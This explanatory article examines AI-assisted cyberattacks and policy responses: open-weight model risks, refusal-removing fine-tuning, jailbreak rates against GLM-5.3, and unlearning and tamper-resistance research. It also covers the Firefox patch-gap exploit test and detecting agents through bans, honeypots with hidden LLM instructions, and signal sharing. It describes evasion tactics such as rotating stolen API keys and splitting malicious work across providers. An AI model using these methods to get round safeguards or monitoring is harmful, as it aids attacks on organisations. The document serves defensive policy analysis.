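Cisco Talos's study of attackers shows where a lack of skill still holds people back. One attacker used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and other secrets from websites through a known flaw. Its list contained 9,180 targets, but the recovered files held data from only 54, or 0.6 percent. The software mislabelled vulnerabilities, and some of its features did not work. Another person, who may have been a legitimate tester, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without logging in once. An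 expert might have noticed much sooner that this was failing.

Skill matters less when an attacker can choose among thousands of weakly protected targets. Zhuo and colleagues point out that automated attacks can be profitable even if they rarely succeed. The FortiGate attacker did not need an unknown flaw, and NopalCyber says AI let the attacker work at a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team.

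A specific, well-defended target is harder to attack because the attacker cannot move on to the next one. Someone has to judge whether the agent's findings are real, react when defenders notice the intrusion, and turn stolen access into money or intelligence. AISI's Zero Energy test showed that the newest closed models can already do much of the technical work, but no one was defending the test network. The need for human skill therefore probably still limits attacks on a bank with an alert security team, but it does little to protect a small company that has left a management page open to the internet with a weak password.

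## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

The Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot have published the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so nobody needs to steal them. AISI and Barry estimate that such models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months. A developer can make many choices before it publishes a model, but afterwards it controls only its own hosted service.

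### Why hosted safeguards do not carry over

Most safeguards on a hosted model, such as classifiers, account reviews and traffic records, are part of the provider's service, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. The weights do include trained refusals, but that person can remove them with further training.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company gave a copy extra training that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

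Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, had similarly found that the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed help with exploit development.

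Hosted models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal bypasses in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses for every user at once, whereas Z.ai can only publish a safer version and hope people switch to it. Open weights may also make closed models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers can study an open-weight model privately to find flaws that similar closed models share.

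### Leaving attack material out of training

A developer can delete dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They reported that the gap in its knowledge persisted through as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens.

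In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of other subjects than removing documents. In the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

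*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* results and disputes how much protection filtering gives. The same model can be written in different mathematical forms, some of which respond much more slowly to retraining. Changing the form of an unfiltered model, which still held the knowledge that filtering removes, took little effort and made it appear as resistant as the filtered one. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that filtering protects a model.

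None of these experiments tried to remove hacking skill, which would be harder to filter out than facts about diseases. Mythos Preview became good at exploits through general progress in coding, so a filter that removed every published exploit would leave much of the ability in place. Filtering the text used to train a base model also can't remove what the model learns in post-training, the later stage in which it practises tasks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". According to Bitdoze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai had added finding vulnerabilities to the practice tasks. Leaving those tasks out might have held back the model's hacking, but finding vulnerabilities is also what defenders most want from it.

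A filter also needs a boundary between defence and attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of 430 tasks based on real vulnerable software, divides each task into three stages. For an old flaw in the web language PHP, the first stage is to explain that poor error handling lets PHP write outside its allotted memory. The second is to write a demonstration that makes PHP crash, and the third is to turn the flaw into something an attacker can use, such as a way to run code. A developer who wanted to filter out only material on the third stage could not rely on the labels in public code collections, which use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

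### Removing an ability afterwards

Developers would prefer to train a model normally, test it, and delete only the abilities that prove dangerous. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Drew Proud and Nick Fram of the AI company Reflection tested several ways to do this on models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they tried to make a model forget the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash, a problem similar to separating hacking from coding.

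Editing all 36 of the model's layers was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46 to 11 percent within six training steps. When Proud and Fram tried to stop the process at the right moment, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before they had removed enough Perl. They then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain, but all five new runs damaged Bash first.

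Editing a single layer worked better at first. In all five runs, it removed about half of the Perl ability and kept damage to other skills within the limits. But retraining on just eight examples restored at least half of what each model had lost.

A model can also appear to have lost information it still contains. Two models trained to hide geographical facts refused to answer any of the 159 direct questions about them. When Proud and Fram had the models judge a list of possible answers that included the right one, the models picked it 91 percent of the time. Some edits to a model's weights are so small that they partly disappear when a developer saves the weights in a less precise number format, as developers usually do for release. A developer therefore has to test the exact files it plans to publish.

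If researchers cannot reliably remove Perl without harming Bash, they will probably struggle to remove exploit writing without harming debugging. Larger models might behave differently. Proud and Fram suggest disrupting the transitions between the steps of an attack, which may do less damage to other abilities than deleting the knowledge behind each step. This is difficult for hacking because legitimate coding agents also have to plan, run tools and recover from errors. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of weaknesses in such general skills. It managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

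*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions a training technique that produces two models, one that has a dangerous ability, for trusted users, and one that lacks it, for everyone else. Proud and Fram plan to try something similar. They would steer what a model learns about one subject into a part of its parameters that the developer can later remove. This would suit differential access well if exploit writing turns out to be separable from a model's other abilities.

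### Making weights resist retraining

Another approach is to make the weights harder to modify without changing what the model knows. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls early work on this promising but immature and technically demanding. Tests since then have been discouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers can consistently undo the best methods within dozens of retraining steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that fewer than 100 examples are enough.

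These defences also tend to stop only the attack their designers had in mind. Proud and Fram trained three models to withstand a technique that removes refusals by editing the weights directly. The models still refused at least 89 percent of the time after that attack, but eight steps of ordinary retraining broke all three. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that, conversely, defences built against retraining can fail against attacks that involve no retraining.

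Supporters reasonably reply that a defence only has to make misuse difficult. But once one person removes the safeguards, they can share the modified model, and everyone else can use it without repeating the work.

Most of these methods protect refusals, so they leave coding skill largely intact but also leave the offensive skill in the model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) more ambitiously aims to stop a released model from later learning a chosen ability, while keeping it useful for everything else. For hacking, the method would have to let a company retrain the model to find bugs in the company's code but not to exploit them.

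### The attack on Firefox

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The test used Firefox's patch gap, the time between when Mozilla publishes changes to the browser's source code and when users receive the update. During that time, anyone can see what Mozilla is about to fix.

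GLM-5.3 used these changes to work out the flaws and built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. For the most recent versions, the model had to combine a flaw revealed by a fix with an unpublished one. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October.

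The low price doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. It spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome and never got a working attack.

A criminal would still have needed victims to visit the page while running a vulnerable version of Firefox, which now gets an update every week. The criminal would also have had to find something valuable among the stolen files or passwords, use it before anyone reacted, and turn it into money without getting caught. None of this requires finding another software flaw, and criminals already do much of it without AI. The experiment therefore shows that one formerly scarce part of an attack has become cheap, but not how many people could carry out the whole attack.

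Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. This puts little burden on defenders and works whichever model an attacker uses, although it is harder for open-source projects that do all their work in public.

### Lambert's argument

Before these results appeared, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models on the site Interconnects, had argued that the world could have coped with an open-weight Mythos. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published there in April, took the question seriously, calling a Mythos-level open model a more nuanced case than earlier scares about open weights, which had concerned more hypothetical risks.

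By 6 October, Lambert thought there was enough evidence to judge the risk from open models. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have caused more incidents, but would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert also expected events to disprove predictions of unprecedented harm from open models.

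On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures known as Black October, Lambert partly retreated, conceding that the original essay should have defined what a "fine" world was and given more credit to AI safety researchers who had soberly predicted a period of instability. Lambert also admitted not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert thinks the important difference is between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. By the end of October, the companies were the main ones to have suffered.

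Attackers may be using GLM-5.3 even though no attacks have been attributed to it. An attacker who runs it privately leaves no records with a provider, and published reports of AI attacks often do not name the model. Five or six weeks is also a short time to discover, investigate and publicise an intrusion. The NCSC has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits the timing of GLM-5.3's release, but it named open models as only one of the causes.

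So far, the evidence supports Lambert's narrower claim that open release did not bring down public infrastructure. It is less informative about the effects of a release in April, before defenders had used their head start.

### Why defenders want private models

Some defenders need a model that no provider can watch, restrict or switch off. Hugging Face, for example, turned to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 intrusion, when the safeguards on American models hindered its work.

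*when guardrails go wrong* presents the Hugging Face case as a clear example of open models making defence easier. Clem Delangue, the company's head, thinks that systems able to stop one such attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, and a single incident cannot settle the question. But the case shows that a defender under attack had a practical use for an unrestricted model and could not get the same help from a closed one.

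Saxe considers it far more dangerous for defenders to use Chinese models than for attackers to get better American open-weight models. If companies in democracies let Chinese models run commands on their servers, the Chinese government could gain indirect influence over much of their infrastructure. The danger is plausible, but Saxe does not cite a case in which a Chinese developer has used its model this way.

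Defenders need private models, but not every new model has to be released immediately. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which nobody can withdraw. If a stronger model were delayed by a few months, defenders would still have the previous one, which may be enough for reading logs or studying malware. The delay would hurt penetration testers more, since they need to imitate the newest attacks.

### Whom each policy binds

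In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent preparation against AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could confine strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, policy can still influence when these abilities spread and how prepared defenders are, but each option reaches only some of the people involved:

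| Option | Whom it binds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers that volunteer or fall under a law such as the EU AI Act | Other developers, and anyone who improves the model later |
| Delayed release | The developer that delays | Rivals that publish sooner |
| Early access for defenders | The developer, and the defenders it selects | Defenders it does not select |
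| Conditions on hosts | Companies that run the model for customers | People who run their own copy |
| Limits on advanced chips | Chip makers and exporters in participating countries | Models already published, and chips already abroad |
| Agreement with Chinese developers | The companies that sign | Everyone else |

**Testing** is most informative when the developer first modifies the model as an attacker would. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The model barely improved, and it completed none of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high cyber risk, and OpenAI released the original model. These results don't show how risky the much stronger open-weight models of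 late 2026 are, but developers can test those models the same way.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that were already public, because a release adds little danger if attackers can download something equally good. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail over a series of releases. If ten successive models are each 10 percent more capable than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the starting model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* therefore proposes asking whether society can currently handle an open release at each level of capability.

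Testing a model after its release can inform defenders but cannot change the decision to release it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out.

**Delayed release** has at least one clear precedent. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

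Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies once someone downloads the weights, and Anthropic found it easy to get around in tests a month later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent user registration.

Two weeks is also very little time for repairs. Under the repair formula used earlier, software whose flaws take an average of a year to repair would still have 96 percent of its known flaws after two weeks. With an average of three months, 86 percent would remain.

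**Early access** for defenders could make a short delay more useful. Bitdoze reports that Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on real software with security teams in China. Browser and operating system makers everywhere would benefit from the same access, because they can find flaws quickly and send out updates within days. A water utility could do little in two weeks, even with a free account.

**Conditions on hosts** matter because the largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Just holding Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes of weights takes at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so many attackers will find it easier to pay a company to run the model for them. A government could require these companies to check their customers, keep records and screen requests. Mistral, a French AI company, has released a small open-weight classifier that anyone can use to screen requests to another model.

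Hosts currently seem to do little of this. Epoch AI's researchers attacked Firefox through several providers, including Z.ai itself, and were never blocked or refused. They had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved like real attackers. Stricter hosts would also block some legitimate defenders, who could still run a private copy if they had the hardware. Attackers with the hardware could do the same, and the rest could use a host in a country without such rules.

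**Limits on advanced chips** can slow a developer that needs thousands of chips to train its next model, which is why Ferren wants to restrict China's access. They do much less against someone who wants to run a published model, because a few dozen chips are easy to rent and hard to trace. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. AISI's estimate of the lag still shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. The restrictions have not kept Chinese open-weight models far behind, but the lag might have shrunk further without them. The limits do little direct harm to American defenders, but they leave defenders in restricted countries with less computing power for their own scans.

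**An agreement with Chinese developers** would cover the companies that currently publish the strongest open-weight models, but none is known to exist. Saxe doubts that one could work, since the United States and China have failed to cooperate on Taiwan, Iran and climate change. A narrow agreement might be more likely to succeed than a ban on open release. Developers could promise to test a retrained copy of each model, warn the makers of affected software and wait an agreed time before publishing the weights. Such a promise would be easier to check than one about secret military agents, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model.

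Chinese companies have some reason to accept, since they use many of the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else. But they also compete with one another. Z.ai lost little by waiting two weeks, while a company that waited six months could lose its customers to a rival that had not signed.

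## Can attackers be stopped by watching what agents do?

Nobody can withdraw a published model, but an attacker who uses one still has to break into somebody else's computers. Governments and companies can therefore let people use capable agents, watch for attacks, and stop the people and machines behind them. In principle, this leaves lawful defenders free to work, because nobody needs to stop a penetration tester who has the owner's permission. But someone has to recognise an attack before it does much damage, and distinguish it from an authorised test that looks the same.

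An attack with many steps gives defenders many chances to notice it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling by Lohn in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce attackers' success. A simple formula shows why. If an attack has n steps, and defenders independently notice each step with probability d, then:

chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − d)ⁿ

For an attack with ten steps, this chance is 60 percent if defenders notice 5 percent of steps, 35 percent if they notice 10 percent, and 11 percent if they notice 20 percent. If obstacles force the attacker to try every step twice, the last figure drops to about 1 percent. So a barrier that an agent eventually gets through is still useful if someone is watching the agent. However, the formula assumes that defenders react in time.

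### An imaginary campaign

Suppose two criminals want to extort money from a software company that stores records for hospitals. They use a hosted model and rented servers:

| Stage | Who could notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account with a model provider under a false name | The provider | Ask for identification or refuse the account |
| Rent servers with a stolen payment card | The cloud host and the card company | Cancel the payment and suspend the servers |
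| Scan the company's systems for weaknesses | The company, and perhaps the cloud host | Block the scanner's addresses |
| Break in with a stolen password | The company and the model provider | Lock the stolen login; close the model account |
| Move through the network and copy the records | The company | Isolate the affected machines |
| Demand a ransom | The company and the police | Preserve evidence and trace the sender |
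| Collect cryptocurrency and exchange it for cash | The currency exchange and the police | Freeze the money and identify the recipient |

The early stages are the best time to stop the criminals, but the evidence is weakest then because a penetration tester also opens accounts, rents servers and scans for weaknesses. The ransom demand is clearly criminal, but by then the criminals have the records.

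Defenders may have little time to stop an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case in which an attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

### What account bans show

A model provider can see one customer attacking many organisations, so a single ban can interrupt all those attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public information. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who they are, before the company bans the accounts.

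The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several, the attackers used other people's accounts. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, took keys for AI services from the companies they broke into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 organisations and getting inside at least 14. The activist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests.

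These periods measure how long the stolen access lasted, and Anthropic may have noticed the attackers before it ended. Even so, the periods are long compared with a three-hour break-in. Banning a stolen key also stops the honest customer's own tools from working until the customer replaces the key.

Attackers can also move between providers. One Russian-speaking criminal stole keys for several companies' models from a single AI firm and automatically switched to them for further attacks. If one provider had blocked its key, the other keys would still have worked. The same attacker then tried unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model by targeting about thirty AI companies in four days. These cases show how attackers get around bans but not how often they do, because a provider can no longer monitor anyone who switches to a rival or a private model.

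In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The company included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the total number banned was higher.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in the period the September report covers. The models' safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Fable was public for less than three months of that period. Most of the attackers in the report used ordinary methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, which do not require the strongest model.

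### Identifiers and decoys

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, writing for IAPS, propose five ways to detect offensive agents. Parts of each already exist:

| Proposal | What exists | What is still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Separate systems from companies such as Microsoft and Cloudflare | A common standard, and a duty to use it in critical infrastructure |
| Decoys for agents | Research projects and commercial products | Large networks that pool what they learn about agents |
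| Automated alert triage | Products from several security companies | Thorough testing in places such as power plants |
| Common alert format | Reports that each AI company writes in its own way | The format itself |
| Exchange for signals about agents | Similar bodies for online fraud and electricity networks | The exchange itself |

An agent identifier is a digital credential that an agent presents to every service it contacts. It contains a unique number, the name of the organisation responsible for the agent, and a list of what the agent may do. A registry records which identifiers are valid. For example, when a hospital's agent sends claims to an insurer, the insurer's system might check the credential and accept them. If the agent then asks for patients' old records, the insurer can block it and call the hospital, which may discover that someone has hijacked the agent.

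Identifiers are much less useful against criminals' agents, which usually won't have them. IAPS wants operators of critical infrastructure to require identifiers from all outside agents, starting with health care and finance. But a missing identifier is a useful warning only if nearly all honest agents have one. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 requests from agents is an attack, and no attacker has an identifier. About 1 in 800 unidentified requests is then an attack if 20 percent of honest requests carry an identifier, and about 1 in 11 if 99 percent do. A hospital that blocked unidentified agents before most honest agents had identifiers would mostly shut out honest ones.

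Decoys work whichever model the attacker uses, even a private one. A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake server, file or password that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. *Hunting for AI hackers LLM agent honeypot* describes ordinary decoy servers that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, adapted to recognise AI agents. The servers had weak passwords and were listed in search engines that hackers use. They included hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person or simple program would not. They also measured how quickly the visitor replied, because agents respond much faster than people.

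By early 2026 the project had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Of these, 14 appeared to come from AI agents, and both tests confirmed only three of them. Agents were rare among attacks on these servers, but the servers mainly attracted people scanning for easy targets. The count also predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn.

Companies can now buy similar decoys. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes one that offers to help any agent that finds it, then raises an alarm if the agent accepts. Decoys can fool skilled people too. In a study that IAPS cites, all 120 professional testers interacted with decoys on a network, even when the researchers had warned them. Agents may become harder to fool, because once someone adds a test for decoys to a popular scaffold, everyone who uses that scaffold gets the test.

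Decoys cause honest users little trouble if a company keeps its own agents away from them. Tracebit, which sells decoys, lets customers list the AI programming agents they have approved. Its product steers those agents away from the decoys and labels any alert that involves an unapproved agent. Someone still has to investigate these alerts, because an unapproved agent may belong to an employee who hasn't told the security team about it.

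### Handling the alarms

More detection produces more alarms, and security teams already have too many. One study cited by IAPS found that teams receive an average of 4,484 a day and leave 67 percent, or about 3,000, unreviewed. Automated triage uses AI to discard false alarms, rank the rest and gather the information analysts need. Some experimental systems have roughly halved the number of alarms people must review. At its current pace, the average team in the study would still leave about 760 a day unreviewed.

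Triage can also speed up the response. In one exercise, an AI system helped analysts cut their average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes, which might be fast enough to stop the three-hour takeover that Anthropic described halfway through. But an attacker could hide instructions in the data that the triage system reads, or the system could dismiss a real attack by mistake. In a power plant, the same alarm can mean an intrusion or a broken pump, and few plants have staff who can tell which.

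A common alert format would help organisations learn from attacks on others. AI companies often name a product in their reports without saying which version of the model the attacker used. Anthropic reported that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but it did not explain how it measured this, and it published the report about two months after detecting the campaign. IAPS wants alerts to state the model version, scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy, in a form that both people and security software can read.

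The format would prioritize details that attackers cannot easily change. Defenders have long shared lists of malicious files and internet addresses, but these now go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The order in which an agent explores a network, or the tools it relies on, may be harder to change. But attackers can also read public alerts and learn which of these patterns to avoid.

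### Joining signals from several companies

If the two criminals in the imaginary campaign split their work among several companies, one model provider might see a request to repair some code, another might see questions about a network, and the cloud host might see a server contacting both. None of these is clear evidence of an attack. An older experiment cited by IAPS shows how much attackers can gain from dividing the work. Two models used together produced malicious code in 43 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent when used separately.

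IAPS's proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would collect such signals from model providers and cloud companies, look for connections, warn likely victims and help members stop the attack. One of its models is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat online fraud. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60 percent of the signals it shares are new to the recipients. Another model is an American programme in which electricity companies automatically send network data to a central team. The programme covers about 70 percent of the North American electricity market.

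Both examples show that competitors can share security data, but signals about agents may be more sensitive. They could include researchers' conversations about unpatched flaws, which a break-in at the exchange would expose. Companies also worry about breaking privacy and competition laws. IAPS suggests methods that let an exchange find matches without seeing all the data, though they add complexity and few organisations use them yet.

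Sharing signals could also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a penetration tester and the others act on its warning, the tester could lose access to several models and rented servers on the same day. An exchange would need a quick appeals process, and members should probably check a warning against their own evidence before closing an account.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

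Cloud companies could make it harder for attackers to rent servers anonymously. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require each provider to have a written programme for verifying customers' identities, which the National Law Review compares with banks' customer checks. Providers would also have to report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would apply to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers and was based partly on a 2021 executive order.

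The government has not put this duty into force. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was due to call again for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft is itself a large cloud company and could afford these checks more easily than a small competitor.

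A narrower rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop people from getting around chip export limits by using the chips remotely. The rule may hinder a foreign AI developer, but it would do little to stop two criminals who rent ten ordinary servers.

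Model providers' existing identity checks suggest how much such checks burden honest users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a check usually takes under five minutes and requires an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The company rejects scans, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents. Most people would spend little time on the check, but someone without an accepted document could lose access.

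Privacy is a larger concern. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic may ask users to provide an ID, a selfie and a digital map of their face if it has flagged their accounts. Anthropic says this lets them appeal instead of simply losing the account. Users have criticised the data-retention policies of Persona, the company that runs the checks.

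Criminals can also get around identity checks. The attacker who targeted thirty AI companies had built automated systems that passed checks at currency exchanges and online marketplaces. The attacker also set up fake verification websites that forwarded victims' details to the real service, so victims unknowingly completed the check for the attacker. Skilled criminals may therefore avoid part of the burden that these checks place on honest users.

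A cloud company could reduce that burden by checking only customers who rent at least 19 high-end chips, the minimum needed to run Kimi K3. This would miss attackers who use smaller models or other people's cloud accounts, but it would cover those who rent hardware to run the largest open-weight models privately.

### How testers could prove their permission

Some organisations that scan the internet for legitimate reasons already identify themselves. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes how GCore Labs included information about itself in its network traffic, so security staff did not have to guess who was scanning them. But anyone can copy such a label, and Palo Alto Networks warns that attackers may use labels associated with authorised testers to mislead defenders.

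A digital signature would be much harder to fake. Before a test, the network's owner could sign a permission that names the tester, the systems, the dates and the allowed methods. The tester would show it to the model provider and cloud host, which could check the signature and confirm that the signer controls those systems. The permission would not cover an attack on a different company, and anyone who stole it could use it only for the named systems and dates.

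Agent identifiers could carry this information, because the proposed formats already have room for who authorised an agent and what it may do. However, companies often order tests to find out whether their staff will notice an intrusion. In those tests, the model provider, the cloud host and a senior manager at the company should be able to see the permission, but the staff on duty should not.

Independent researchers often have no individual agreement with the owner of the systems they test. Companies that run bug bounties could publish a signed permission that covers anyone who follows the rules. This would show what a researcher may test but not prove that the researcher is honest. One of the attackers in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted.

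### Attackers out of reach

An attacker who runs a model on privately owned computers avoids both the model provider and the cloud host. Only the target, its network suppliers and, if the attacker wants money, the companies that handle the payment can then notice anything. By the formula at the start, if defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing each step they can observe, the attacker's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 35 to 59 percent when they can observe only five of the ten steps. Even an agent that runs itself would need computing power and money, which it could seek through fraud, hijacked computers and cloud services, according to IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. Each of these methods could expose the agent.

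One response to lost visibility is to identify attackers more aggressively. Researchers are studying whether a person's writing style could link accounts at different providers. This might reveal a banned attacker who has returned, but it could also unmask a dissident or a journalist. IAPS wants more research on identifying attackers but warns that it may be better not to pursue some of these techniques.

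Detection also does not lead to an arrest when a government protects the attacker. Anthropic linked the self-rebuilding malware to Russian state espionage. It could ban the accounts and share information with other governments, but Russia is unlikely to arrest its own spies. Spies also don't demand or collect ransoms, so their attacks lack the last two stages of the imaginary campaign. When a state runs its own model on its own computers, almost all detection has to happen inside the victim's network, and a small hospital or water utility may have nobody watching.
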